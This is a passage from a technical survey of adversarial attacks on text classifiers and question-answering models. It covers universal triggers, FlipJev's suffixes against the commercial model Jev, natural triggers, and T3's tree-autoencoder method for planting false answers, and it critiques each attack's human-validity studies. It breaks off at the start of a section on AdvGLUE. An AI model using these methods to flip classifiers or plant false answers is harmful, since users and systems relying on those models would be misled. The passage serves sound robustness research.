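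| Claims attacked | F1 without a trigger | F1 with ordinary triggers | F1 with the similarity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |
| Supported, aiming for "refuted" | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |

These are averages over the ten strongest triggers in each direction. Much of the original attack therefore seems to have depended on changing the claim's meaning. But the similarity objective didn't remove every negation. The strongest trigger for making supported claims look refuted was now "never", which reduced F1 to 0.048. The next strongest, "every", reduced it only to 0.637. The appendix counts two negations among the new top 18, but the main text mentions only one.

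Recent work uses the simpler method of banning words. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's fixed question about a text, such as whether a news story is about sport. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. The black-box attack uses only these probabilities. It makes random word-level edits to a short suffix and keeps the versions that most raise the probability of "no".

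Suffixes built on ten documents each, one per dataset, changed Jev's answer from a correct "yes" to "no" on 114 of 264 new documents (43%). A neutral note of similar purpose changed none. The suffix for encyclopedia entries was "is 'no' accurate for category of question below". Another suffix, found using scientific papers, changed 90–100% of the answers in five other datasets, although each dataset used a different question.

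The suffixes must not contain any word that names the subject of the question, so for sport they exclude "team" and "league". Liu and colleagues conclude that the correct answer can't change. This conclusion is more convincing here than it would be for "nobody". Eight of the nine suffixes for ordinary documents contain "no" or "false", but a stray question about whether "no" is accurate doesn't deny that a story is about sport.

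### What people judged

None of these teams tested whether people still give the original label or answer to a text with the trigger or keyword edits in it. Cheng and colleagues, Sadrizadeh and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues relied on software, while Liu and colleagues relied on their list of banned words. Wallace and colleagues labeled some texts by hand, but these were outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that they had triggered into writing racist text.

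HotFlip tested whether meaning survives, but only for changed characters. Crowdworkers sorted 600 news texts, half of them altered, by topic. Their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered texts. People easily understand words with typos, so the result is weak evidence that meaning survives when whole words are replaced.

In the fact-checking study, two annotators judged 312 new claims that GPT-2 had written to include trigger words. They rated the writing quality at 4.48 out of 5 on average and chose the correct label for each claim, with a third annotator settling disagreements. Measured against those labels, the fact checker scored 0.635 F1 on claims built from the similarity-based triggers, so its mistakes on them were real. But nobody judged the original claims with a single trigger word added to the front, even though those additions had caused the large drops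 in F1.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested natural-sounding triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. Their attack is sentence-level because it replaces the word-by-word search with a network that generates a whole phrase from a list of random numbers. They used the gradient to adjust those numbers. One trigger, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. A trigger of the same length built by the earlier method cut it to 15.5%.

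Crowdworkers then judged whether 675 texts seemed natural, with five people rating each text. They found 83.1% of the unaltered texts natural, compared with 44.3% of those with the new triggers and 22.8% of those with the earlier triggers. Readable triggers are thus harder to spot, but most texts containing them still seemed unnatural.

A fluent trigger can also make a clearer claim than gibberish, which makes it more likely to change the correct label. In the inference task, Song and colleagues put "the man drowned in hospital and died in" before the second sentence of pairs labelled neutral, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 3.3%. If the first sentence describes a man playing the guitar, a reader might reasonably call the altered second sentence a contradiction. The crowdworkers judged only how natural the texts were, so the study doesn't show how many of the model's answers were wrong.

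## One method at both levels: how T3 builds its sentences

T3 (Wang and colleagues, 2020) searches over numbers instead of words, much as Song and colleagues did for their natural triggers. But T3 generates a new sentence for each text it attacks, aiming to cause one particular wrong output.

T3 has two versions, T3(Word) and T3(Sent). Both add one generated sentence and leave every word of the original text in place, whereas TextFooler replaces words in the original. Wang and colleagues put the added sentence in front of a review and at the end of a question-answering passage. "Word" and "Sent" refer to where in the added sentence's grammatical tree the attack makes its changes.

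In one Yelp review, a customer complains, "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around". T3(Sent) copied this sentence, changed "donkeys" to "chickens" and put the copy at the front of the review. The original sentence and the closing "this place is awful!!!" stayed in place, but the predicted rating went from the most negative to the most positive. Although T3(Sent) is the sentence-level version, the sentence it added differs from the customer's by only one word.

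The first version of the paper, *AdvCodec* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019), included a "scatter attack" that the 2020 paper leaves out. The attack alters the original text by inserting single words at various points in a review. In a complaint about a rude employee, it turned "when i asked for the help" into "when i asked perfect for the help".

### From words up to the root

T3 works on a dependency tree, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. Here is the tree for "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", a sentence that T3 later alters:

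```
ROOT
└─ ended
   ├─ Trump
   │  └─ Donald
   ├─ series
   │  └─ the
   └─ 1989
      └─ in
```

Each link has a label for the grammatical relation. For example, "Trump" is the subject of "ended", and "series" is its object. The parser adds the ROOT node, which has no word of its own, above the main verb.

SCPN, the paraphrasing network, used a different kind of tree, in which phrases branch into smaller phrases and words appear only at the ends of the branches. In a dependency tree, every node below ROOT is a word. Wang and colleagues loosely call all of these nodes "leaves", although some, such as "ended" and "series", have other words below them.

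A network called the encoder turns the tree into vectors. T3 uses the Child-Sum Tree-LSTM, which Tai, Socher and Manning (2015) introduced in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. An ordinary LSTM carries a memory from each word to the next, whereas a Tree-LSTM carries it upwards, from each word to the one it depends on. At each node it computes

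memory = i × u + Σ f(k) × memory(k)

output = o × tanh(memory)

where k runs over the nodes directly below. The new content, u, depends on the node's own word and on the outputs from below. The gates i, f(k) and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each quantity passes through, and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. The network learns the weights behind all of these during training.

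Each of these quantities is actually a list of numbers, but this example uses a single number for each. If i is 0.9 and u is 0.8 at "series", and the memory from "the" is 0.5 with a gate of 0.1, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, nearly all of it from "series". Every branch has its own gate, so the network can keep most of what comes from a noun and almost nothing from an article.

Adding up the branches ignores their order. T3 therefore extends each branch's vector with a second vector for its grammatical relation, so the encoder can distinguish "Trump ended the series" from "the series ended Trump". At ROOT, a single vector of 300 numbers represents the whole sentence.

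### From the root back down to words

Wang and colleagues designed their own decoder, which reverses the process. It starts at ROOT and works down the same tree one level at a time:

h(j) = LSTM(h(i), w(i), d(i, j))

To compute the vector h(j) for node j, the decoder combines the vector h(i) of the node above it, the vector w(i) of the word just chosen at that node, and a vector d(i, j) for the relation between the two nodes. It then uses h(j) to score every word in its vocabulary and chooses the one with the highest score. In the example, it would write "ended" first, then "Trump", "series" and "1989", and finally "Donald", "the" and "in".

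The decoder follows the tree of the original sentence, so its output has the same number of words in the same grammatical roles. The grammar can still be wrong. For example, the tree has a place for a preposition before the date, but the decoder may choose the wrong one and write "on 1988" instead of "in 1988".

Together, the encoder and decoder form an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress an input and then reproduce it. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 500,000 Yelp reviews. The training minimises

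L = −average of log p(x | s, z)

where x is a sentence, s is its tree and z is the vector from the encoder. On test reviews this loss was 0.63, compared with 1.43 for an autoencoder built from ordinary LSTMs. If both figures are averages per word, the tree version gave the right word a probability of typically about 53% and the ordinary one about 24%, though the tree version also had the sentence's grammar to work from. Attacks that used the ordinary autoencoder did much less damage.

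The same Yelp-trained autoencoder also generated the sentences for attacks on Wikipedia passages. Its training on reviews of restaurants and shops may explain some of the odder wording in its sentences about television history and complexity theory.

### Shifting one vector or all of them

T3(Sent) changes only the vector at ROOT. It adds a list of 300 numbers, called the perturbation, to that vector, and the decoder generates a sentence from the result. Every word descends from ROOT, so changing its vector can alter any of them, and the attack cannot directly change one word while keeping the others fixed. But the words are more likely to fit together, because the decoder learned to generate whole sentences from single vectors like this one.

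T3(Word) perturbs the vector at every word instead. For the seven words above, it can adjust 2,100 numbers. It can change one word to strengthen the attack even if the new word no longer fits those around it. In the paper's illustration, the seed "I had an emergency situation" becomes "I had an appalled situation". This makes T3(Word) the more effective attack, but readers prefer the language of T3(Sent).

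The paper gives equations for decoding from ROOT but none for decoding from separate word vectors. The instructions with Wang and colleagues' code require a trained autoencoder for T3(Sent) and don't mention T3(Word), so the word version may turn each vector into a word more directly.

### The seed sentence

An attack begins with a seed, the sentence that T3 will alter. For a review, almost any sentence can be the seed. Wang and colleagues took one at random from the review itself and put the altered copy at the front, where it also remains when BERT cuts off a long review after 512 word pieces.

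Question answering needs a more careful choice. One passage about the BBC's *Doctor Who* describes how Jonathan Powell, the controller of BBC 1, suspended production in 1989. The question is "Who ended the series in 1989?", and the attacker wants the answer "Donald Trump". A program builds the seed as follows:

1. A semantic role labeller, which identifies who did what to whom, splits the question into its verb and the phrases around it.
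2. A set of rules removes the phrase with the question word, leaving "someone ended the series in 1989".
3. The program finds the attacked model's original answer in the passage and takes the whole phrase around it.
4. It replaces the answer in that phrase with the false one and puts the phrase into the gap: "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989."

Taking the whole phrase preserves small words such as the "in" of "in 1989", so a false date still fits the grammar.

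Wang and colleagues also tried two other kinds of seed, a random sentence from the passage and a copy of the sentence that contains the answer, each with a false answer in it. They ran T3(Word) against BERT with the same number of search steps for every kind of seed. Seeds made from questions lowered BERT's F1 score from 88.6 to 33.2, while copies of the answer sentence lowered it to 55.2 and random sentences to 74.4. This fits the AddSent results on models that match the question's words to words in the passage.

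Unlike AddSent's altered question, T3's seed flatly contradicts the passage, and the search has to remove the contradiction afterwards.

### Moving the target ahead of its rivals

The encoder turns the seed into z, which is the ROOT vector for T3(Sent) or all the word vectors joined together for T3(Word). T3 then searches for the perturbation z* that minimises

‖z*‖ + c × f(z + z*)

where ‖z*‖ is the size of the perturbation, f is the targeted loss, and c sets how much the loss counts relative to the size. Both the objective and the loss come from work on images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For a target class t, the loss is

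f = max(ℓ − Z(t), −κ)

Z(t) is the attacked model's logit for the target class, and ℓ is the highest logit among the other classes. The attacked model takes the generated sentence and the full original text as input. Once Z(t) exceeds ℓ by the constant κ, a larger lead does not improve the objective further. The margin ε in Seq2Sick has a similar role.

Suppose an attacker wants five stars for the cold-soup review. The logits below are invented, and κ is 1.

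| Added sentence | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | ℓ − Z(t) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered seed | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 3.1 − (−1.0) = 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Partway through the search | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| End of the search | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 − 2.9 = −1.3 | −1.0 |

Partway through the search, the model predicts four stars, so the highest-scoring class other than the target is now four stars instead of one star. By the end, five stars leads by 1.3, and the loss has reached its minimum of −1. A larger κ would push the search toward a larger lead, but would probably also change the sentence more.

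The value of c determines whether a successful attack lowers the objective. If the final perturbation has a size of 2.5 and c is 1, the objective falls from 4.1 to 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0). If c is only 0.4, the objective is 1.64 for the unaltered seed and 2.1 for the successful attack, so the search would favor leaving the seed unchanged. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues adopted its binary search method to set both c and κ, and ran the search for 100 steps.

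The loss uses logits rather than probabilities because, when a model is almost certain of another class, the target's probability is so close to zero that small changes to the input barely move it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that, for one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about a half near a successful attack. A value of c big enough to start the search is then far too big later on, and the size of the change no longer influences the search. Logits rise much more evenly between the original and the attack.

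For question answering, T3 adds two losses of the same form, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. If "Jonathan" has a start score of 7.0 and "Donald" 5.0, while "Powell" has an end score of 6.5 and "Trump" 6.0, the loss is 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. BERT adds an answer's start and end scores, so a false answer that leads on both is certain to have the highest total.

### Words that can change gradually

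T3 finds which way to shift z by following the gradient from the attacked model's logits back through the added words and the decoder. This makes it a white-box attack, although its finished sentences also work on other models. The decoder's last step interrupts the gradient because it picks the highest-scoring word, and a tiny shift in z usually leaves that choice unchanged, which gives the search no direction.

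Wang and colleagues solve this with a technique from Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, who used it to train a network to write sentences with a chosen sentiment or tense. During the search, the decoder doesn't choose a word. It calculates probabilities for all of them:

probabilities = softmax(scores / τ)

Suppose the scores for one position are 2.0 for "series", 1.5 for "program" and 0.5 for "show". At temperature τ = 1, the probabilities are 55%, 33% and 12%. The attacked model receives the average of the three word vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Hu and colleagues call this average, which corresponds to no real word, a "soft" word embedding. It changes smoothly as z changes, so the gradient can show whether slightly more weight on "program" would help the attack.

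An attacker needs actual text, so T3 lowers the temperature as the search goes on. At τ = 0.1, the same scores give "series" 99.3%, so the soft word is nearly a real one. At the end, the decoder writes the highest-scoring word at each position, which changes the sentence less when the temperature is low. T3 also runs the decoded text through the attacked model and continues the search if the output isn't the target.

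### Choosing the answer or only its place

T3 has two kinds of attack on question answering. In an answer-targeted attack, the attacker fixes a false answer, such as "Donald Trump", beforehand. In a position-targeted attack, the attacker chooses only where in the added sentence the model should find its answer, and the search can change the words there.

The search could easily spoil a fixed answer. If it changed "Donald" to "Ronald", the model might output the wrong false name. T3 prevents this with a formula that it applies to each word of the planted answer:

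word used = g₁ × decoded word + g₂ × seed word

An answer-targeted attack sets g₁ to 0 and g₂ to 1, which restores the seed's words in place of the decoder's output. A position-targeted attack sets g₁ to 1 and g₂ to 0, which keeps the decoder's output. Wang and colleagues call g₁ and g₂ gates, but they are switches, unlike the gates of the Tree-LSTM, whose values the network calculates.

One position-targeted attack started from the question "Why would a teacher's college exist?" According to the passage, such colleges serve and protect the public interest. T3(Sent) added, "A friend's school exist for community, serving a private businesses". The attacker did not choose that reason in advance. A position-targeted attack controls only where in the text the model finds its answer, so the attacker needs an answer-targeted attack to make the model give a specific wrong answer. The position-targeted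 attack can change more words and lowers the model's scores somewhat further.

### The check against contradictions

The question-based seed contradicts the passage, and the objective discourages the search from moving far from the seed. Keeping the perturbation small may help the sentence stay readable, but it doesn't make the sentence compatible with the passage. For compatibility, T3 relies on a separate rule that the added sentence must share no words with the passage sentence that contains the correct answer. If the two sentences share a word, the search continues. The attack counts as a failure if the search finds no acceptable sentence within the maximum number of steps.

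Two sentences can contradict each other without sharing a word, as "Our server was attentive" and "The waiter ignored us" do. This rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the added sentence won't contradict the correct answer, although Wang and colleagues say it does. The rule also can't distinguish a synonym from a change of fact, because both remove a word from the seed. Replacing "series" with "program" leaves the seed's false claim more or less intact, whereas replacing "1989" with "1988" makes it a claim about another year.

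The rule is also too strict, since two harmless sentences often share "a" or "the". Taken literally, it would reject some of the paper's own examples. "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" shares "a" with the sentence about Jonathan Powell. An attack on a passage about American television also shares "networks" with the answer sentence, so an exception for small grammatical words wouldn't explain why all these examples passed. Wang and colleagues probably ran a looser check than the one they describe.

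Reviews have no answer sentence, so this rule doesn't apply to them. T3 also doesn't ban opinion words, whereas Wallace and colleagues banned them from their triggers. To make a positive review look negative, T3(Sent) changed "Food quality is consistent as well" to "Food quality is consistent appalled well". The original praise is still there further down, but a model that reacts to the new first sentence is reacting to a word that is actually negative.

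### From the question to the finished sentence

In the *Doctor Who* attack, T3(Sent) changed every word of the seed that it was allowed to change:

| Seed | Donald | Trump | ended | the | series | in | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Added sentence** | Donald | Trump | ends | a | program | on | 1988 |

The gates preserved the name, and the tree kept the other words in their grammatical roles. Only the changed year clearly separates the sentence from the question. A reader looking for the person who ended the series in 1989 has no reason to accept a sentence about 1988, but the attacked model changed its answer from "Jonathan Powell" to "Donald Trump". The attack on "Who served his dinner?", a question about Nikola Tesla, depends on an equally small difference. T3(Sent) added "Donald Trump serves her supper", in which "supper" means much the same as "dinner" and only "her" refers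 to someone else.

T3(Word) produced rougher sentences. For "Who announced the game play-by-play for Super Bowl 50?", it added "Donald Trump announces a games plays, with, plays in ultra bowls 40." Most of the replacements are close to the original words, such as "ultra" for "super" and "40" for "50", but T3(Word) seems to have replaced each word without regard to the others. In "a games plays", for example, a singular article precedes two plural nouns. For a question about what Tesla did to his feet at night, it added "She did for her ft in evening Donald Trump."

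That last failure comes partly from the attacker's choice of a person's name as the answer to what somebody did to his feet. No surrounding words could have made that sentence sensible. The paper's examples for the two versions also come from different questions, so they are a poor basis for comparing the quality of the writing.

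## What T3 did to models and to readers

Wang and colleagues tested T3 on two tasks, predicting Yelp star ratings and answering SQuAD questions. For ratings, they attacked BERT and SAM, a classifier built on an LSTM. For questions, they attacked BERT and BiDAF, which Jia and Liang had also attacked in 2017. All three designs date from 2016 to 2018, so the success rates come from models much weaker than current ones.

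### Forcing a star rating

BERT and SAM learned from 500,000 Yelp reviews to predict ratings of one to five stars, and each predicted the exact rating for about 70% of unaltered test reviews. The attack tried to make the models predict five stars for reviews with fewer than three stars, and one star for reviews with more than three.

Wang and colleagues compared T3 with Seq2Sick and TextFooler, and allowed those two attacks to edit only the added sentence. The researchers also replaced Seq2Sick's keyword loss with the highest logit minus the target's logit, nearly the same as T3's loss. The table gives the share of reviews that received the chosen rating.

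| Attack | BERT, white-box | BERT, black-box | SAM, white-box | SAM, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3(Word) | 99.0% | 49.9% | 95.6% | 51.6% |
| T3(Sent) | 46.6% | 18.7% | 75.6% | 33.5% |
| Seq2Sick | 97.4% | 21.8% | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| TextFooler | Not tested | 4.2% | Not tested | 11.3% |

The black-box figures for T3 and Seq2Sick are transfer results. The 49.9% figure, for example, comes from sentences written to attack SAM and then tested on BERT.

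With white-box access, Seq2Sick did almost as well as T3(Word). An attacker who can see the gradients and add one sentence containing any words apparently doesn't need a tree autoencoder to control the rating. T3(Word) had a clear advantage only in transfer, where it succeeded more than twice as often as Seq2Sick against BERT.

One example suggests that T3(Word) transfers well partly because it adds words that really are negative, though the example may not be typical. T3(Word) changed "It's quite busy and not very big but people don't normally stay long" to "It's quite busy and thieves very big but people don't normally stay accusing". Almost any sentiment classifier should give the second version a lower rating because of "thieves" and "accusing", whichever model the attacker used to find those words.

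TextFooler's 4.2% is weak evidence of how well the method works in general. TextFooler normally replaces the words that matter most to the model's prediction, but here most of those words were in the original review, and it could change only the added sentence. Swapping synonyms in that sentence is unlikely to outweigh a full page of complaints.

In the black-box test on BERT, the untargeted success rates were 68.6% for T3(Word), 51.0% for Seq2Sick, 47.8% for T3(Sent) and 31.8% for TextFooler. These rates seem to include reviews that BERT would have misrated anyway, since Wang and colleagues report BERT's accuracy under T3(Sent) as 36.3% and the untargeted success rate as 63.7%, which add up to 100%. BERT misrates 29.7% of unaltered reviews, so TextFooler's sentences added only about two percentage points to its errors. This should affect the targeted rates much less, because a model that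 misrates an ordinary review will usually be off by one star, not four.

The scatter attack was nearly as effective as adding a whole sentence. It produced the chosen rating in 97.6% of white-box attacks on BERT. It inserted 10 words on average, while the added sentences averaged 19. It transferred less well, succeeding in 29.8% of transfer attacks on BERT.

### Planting an answer

Wang and colleagues tested question answering on the same 1,000 SQuAD questions as Jia and Liang. They scored the answer-targeted attacks by F1 against the correct answer and by the share of the model's answers that exactly matched the planted one.

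| Attack | BERT, F1 | BERT, planted answer | BiDAF, F1 | BiDAF, planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | – | 70.6 | – |
| T3(Word) | 47.3 | 43.4% | 23.6 | 71.2% |
| T3(Sent) | 55.2 | 32.1% | 34.4 | 53.3% |
| AddSent | 52.6 | Not reported | 32.0 | Not reported |
| Universal triggers | Not reported | 1.4% | Not reported | 21.2% |

T3(Sent) looks slightly weaker by F1 alone than AddSent, which was three years old in 2020. Unlike AddSent, however, T3 does not need crowdworkers to repair its sentences.

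Under T3(Word), BERT gave exactly the correct answer to 43.2% of the questions and exactly the planted answer to 43.4%. Only 13.4% of its answers matched neither, which is less than the 18.8% of questions on which it had missed the exact answer before the attack. Nearly all the new errors were therefore the planted answer, which is the goal of a targeted attack.

The gap between 43.4% and 1.4% is much less informative, because T3 searched for a new sentence for every question, while the triggers were fixed strings that Wallace and colleagues had built against BiDAF for only four types of question. A random sample of SQuAD contains many questions of other types, such as those that begin with "what" or "how". On BiDAF, three of the four triggers had worked on nearly half of the questions they were built for, about twice the 21.2% here.

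Wang and colleagues also conclude that BERT is more vulnerable than older models, but their evidence for this is weak. In their position-targeted attacks, where T3 chooses the false answer's words itself, T3(Word) lowered BERT's F1 by 55.4 points and BiDAF's by 53.0. But BERT started 18 points higher, so it lost a smaller share of its original score, 63% compared with BiDAF's 75%. BiDAF also gave the planted answer far more often. On the ratings, T3(Word) did slightly better against BERT than against SAM, but T3(Sent) did much worse.

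Letting T3 choose the false answer helped T3(Word) far more than T3(Sent). T3(Word) lowered BERT's F1 to 33.2 with that choice and 47.3 without it, while T3(Sent) lowered it to 53.8 with the choice and 55.2 without it.

#### Sentences built against another model

The answer-targeted sentences from T3(Word) worked almost as well on a second copy of BERT, with the same design but different learned weights, as on the first, lowering F1 to 49.0. They were less effective against a model with a different design. Sentences built against BiDAF lowered BERT's F1 only to 55.9, whereas AddSent lowered it to 51.9. Sentences built against BERT lowered BiDAF's F1 to 34.2, whereas AddSent lowered it to 27.8. An attacker who didn't know what kind of model they faced would therefore have done more damage with AddSent.

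That comparison covers only the fall in F1. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a transferred sentence produced the planted answer, the figure that would matter most to someone trying to make a closed system give a particular false answer.

The T3 paper says that attacks transfer more easily from stronger models to weaker ones, citing BERT and BiDAF. The effect is smaller than the final scores of 34.2 for BiDAF and 55.9 for BERT suggest, because most of that gap existed before the attack. T3(Word) lowered BiDAF's score by 36.4 points and BERT's by 32.7.

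### Moving the added sentence

Wang and colleagues built sentences to fool one copy of BERT, placed them at the start, middle or end of the text, and tested them on a second copy.

| Place of the sentence | Chosen rating, T3(Word) | Chosen rating, T3(Sent) | F1 on questions, T3(Word) | F1 on questions, T3(Sent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 82.0% | 21.7% | 36.3 | 47.0 |
| Middle | 67.8% | 17.4% | 43.4 | 56.7 |
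| End | 73.9% | 22.0% | 36.4 | 52.0 |

A lower F1 means a stronger attack, so every column shows that the attack was weakest in the middle of the text. Wang and colleagues infer that BERT attends more to both ends of a text than to its middle.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. The search had fitted the review sentences to the front of the review, so they might be expected to work best there. That can't explain the question-answering results, because T3 had built those sentences for the end of the passage and they worked at least as well at the front. The ratings for sentences placed at the end of a review may also understate the attack, since BERT doesn't process the end of a very long review.

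The sentence-level attack also proved fragile in the position test. With the sentence in front, T3(Sent)'s success rate fell from 46.6% on the original copy of BERT to 21.7% on a second copy, so retraining the same design was enough to stop more than half of its successful attacks. T3(Word)'s success rate fell from 99.0% to 82.0%.

### What readers were asked to do

The human study had two parts. In the first, 28 crowdworkers chose the text with the better language in each of 600 pairs. Each pair contained one text from T3(Word) and one from T3(Sent), built from the same seed sentence for the same passage. At least five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. T3(Sent) won 65.67% of these votes for reviews and 69.50% for question answering.

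Both texts in a pair started from the same seed, so the vote is good evidence that changing the ROOT vector gives better language than changing each word's vector. The preference may still be mild, because a majority of five workers would choose T3(Sent) for about 66% of the pairs even if each worker independently had only a 58.5% chance of preferring it.

The vote also only compares T3(Sent) with T3(Word), since no pair included a sentence written by a person. T3(Sent) produced sentences such as "donald trump sort in network is featured if this first started" and "concentrated containers produce rapidly", which could win every comparison and still strike readers as strange. Wang and colleagues write that people notice the attacks much less than models do, but they never asked anyone to spot altered text, so the study doesn't measure naturalness.

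In the second part, Wang and colleagues tested validity with 100 original and 100 attacked texts for each task. A total of 505 crowdworkers labelled the reviews or answered the questions. Several people responded to each item, and the majority answer counted.

| | Original | T3(Sent) | T3(Word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the sentiment of reviews | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| F1 on questions | 90.99 | 81.78 | 82.90 |

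The human sentiment score of 0.82 for T3(Word) probably comes from the scatter attack, which the 2019 version of the paper says was used for the T3(Word) reviews in that test. The 2020 version omits the scatter attack but prints the same score beside the models' scores on reviews with an added sentence, so readers would assume that people rated those reviews too. If both versions report the same test, nobody has measured how people rate reviews that begin with a T3(Word) sentence.

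People also had an easier task than the models. They almost certainly chose only between positive and negative, because 95% accuracy is implausible for predicting the exact number of stars, where trained models reach 70%. Comparing people's 82% accuracy on the adversarial text with BERT's five-class accuracy of 36.3% under T3(Sent) therefore exaggerates the difference. It is fairer to compare the rise in people's errors, from 5% to 18%, with the 46.6% of reviews for which T3(Sent) moved BERT's prediction to the opposite end of the scale.

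### Whether readers were barely affected

Wang and colleagues conclude that the added sentences barely affect people. They put the drop in human performance at around 10% for both tasks and call this better than AddSent, which lowered it by 14%.

Human accuracy on reviews fell 13 points from 95%, a relative loss of 13.7%. The 14% for AddSent is calculated the same way, as a 13.1-point fall from 92.6%, so T3 reduced people's accuracy on reviews about as much as AddSent did on questions. The error rate on reviews more than tripled, from 5% to 18%. With 100 reviews in each group, chance could account for part of the gap, but the true loss is likely between 4 and 22 points.

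Some of these readers may not have made a mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the added words often express the opposite sentiment, and they argue that people can ignore abnormal words and judge by the context. Most readers did, but a sentence like "Food quality is consistent appalled well" at the top of a review still gives a person a reason, though a garbled one, to call the review negative.

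On question answering, people lost 9.2 points with T3(Sent) and 8.1 with T3(Word). Comparing these losses with AddSent's is misleading because AddSent's human score is the worst result over up to five versions of each passage, whereas T3 has only one version. AddOneSent is a closer match, and people lost only 3.4 points under it. Around a fifth of AddOneSent's passages seem never to have received an added sentence, so the loss on those that did was probably nearer 4.3 points. By this measure, T3 misled people about twice as much as AddOneSent. However, crowdworkers filtered AddOneSent's sentences, and T3's rule against shared words is a poor substitute for that filtering.

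With only 100 questions, the study is too small to establish whether T3 misleads people answering them. If each answer were simply right or wrong, a fall from 91 to 82 correct answers would be compatible with a true loss of zero to about 19 points.

#### The tied votes

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why the fall in F1 may not be due to the attack. The most substantial is that when two answers tied for votes, they picked one at random. Always picking the answer closer to the truth raised the score for T3(Word) from 82.90 to 89.17, less than two points below the score for the originals.

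But they report no such correction for the originals, where ties must have lowered the score too. If the correction had raised the originals' score by as much as it raised T3's, the originals would have scored 97.3, and the gap would again be 8.1 points. The real gain on the originals was probably smaller, because people made fewer errors on them, so the true gap is likely between 1.8 and 8.1 points. Jia and Liang also picked at random when all three of their workers disagreed, so correcting only T3's score would make the comparison with AddSent uneven too.

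More seriously, treating ties as noise can hide errors that the attack caused. If four people read the *Doctor Who* passage and two answer "Jonathan Powell" while the other two answer "Donald Trump", the added sentence has caused the tie by misleading half of the readers, but the corrected score would record no error.

#### The wrong answers and the longer texts

The second reason T3 gives is that most of people's wrong answers were not the planted one. It gives no percentage, but the finding agrees with AddSent, where about a quarter of people's new errors came from the added sentence. This is good evidence that people don't fail in the way models do. It doesn't show that the sentence was harmless, because a confusing sentence can also distract someone into copying the wrong phrase from the original passage. Even among distracted readers, few would choose "Donald Trump" as the answer to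 what Tesla did to his feet at night.

The third reason is length. The attacked passages were about 12 words or word pieces longer than the originals, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this made the task harder. The *Doctor Who* passage already has nearly 100 words, so another dozen should make little difference by themselves. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to some of the passages would have shown whether length alone made the task harder.

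*JevOut* (2026), a more recent study, includes a control of this sort. Its attack adds natural-sounding context to make a model switch to a chosen wrong answer. Three annotators judged a mix of 250 contexts that had worked and 100 that had passed the same automatic checks but hadn't worked. They didn't know which were which or what the target answer was. A context counted as valid only if most of them found it natural, thought the original answer was still the only correct one, and saw no decisive new evidence in it. Of the successful contexts, 91.6% were valid, compared with 93.0% of the unsuccessful ones. The rates are close, so it's unlikely that the attack succeeded mostly by changing the correct answer. T3's study included no unsuccessful attacks, so it can't separate the effect of the words that fooled the model from the effect of any odd sentence.

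T3's figures do support a more modest claim, that the models were far more easily misled than people. The 2020 paper's table of human results lists people's F1 beside the models' exact-match scores, which makes the models look worse than they should. On F1 alone, the position-targeted attacks lowered BERT's score by 34.8 points with T3(Sent) and 55.4 with T3(Word), while people's scores fell by eight or nine. Most of BERT's new errors in question answering must therefore have been real errors, made on questions that people could still answer correctly.

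### What better language cost

Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the freedom to change each word separately and the quality of the language. Readers preferred T3(Sent)'s sentences about two times in three, but T3(Sent) was the weaker attack in every white-box test. As an example, they cite the 20-point gap in targeted success on SAM, but the gap on BERT was 52 points. For planted answers, the gap was smaller, at 11 points on BERT and 18 on BiDAF.

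The better language of T3(Sent) did not improve validity. People's accuracy on reviews was 0.82 for both versions, and on questions they scored about a point lower with T3(Sent), a difference too small to be meaningful. An attacker who only wants the model to fail while readers still answer correctly therefore gains nothing from the sentence-level version, at least on questions, where the comparison is fair because both versions added a sentence.

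An attacker who also needs the text to escape notice has more reason to choose T3(Sent), but the study doesn't show how often that text would go unnoticed. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used the same sentence-level method, which changes T3's ROOT vector, and discarded between 89% and 97% of the resulting texts. They dropped some because they failed to transfer to other models, and others because people disagreed about the label or chose a different one.

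## Fourteen attacks filtered by people: Adversarial GLUE

The human tests of TextFooler, SCPN and T3 used different texts, questions and judges, which makes their results hard to compare. In 2021 Wang and colleagues, a team that included three of T3's authors, built Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) to put many attacks through the same checks. It draws on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of tests for language models:

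- SST-2: is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- QQP: do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing?
- MNLI: does a second sentence follow from the first, contradict it or do neither?
- RTE: does a second sentence follow from the first or not?
- QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question?

AdvGLUE measures only untargeted success, even for T3.

### Which attack counts as which level

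Five of the fourteen attacks work at word level, five work at sentence level, and four are sets of texts that people wrote. StressTest and CheckList each supply one of the sentence-level attacks and one of the human-written sets.

| Level | Attack | What it does | Items in the test set | Checked by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
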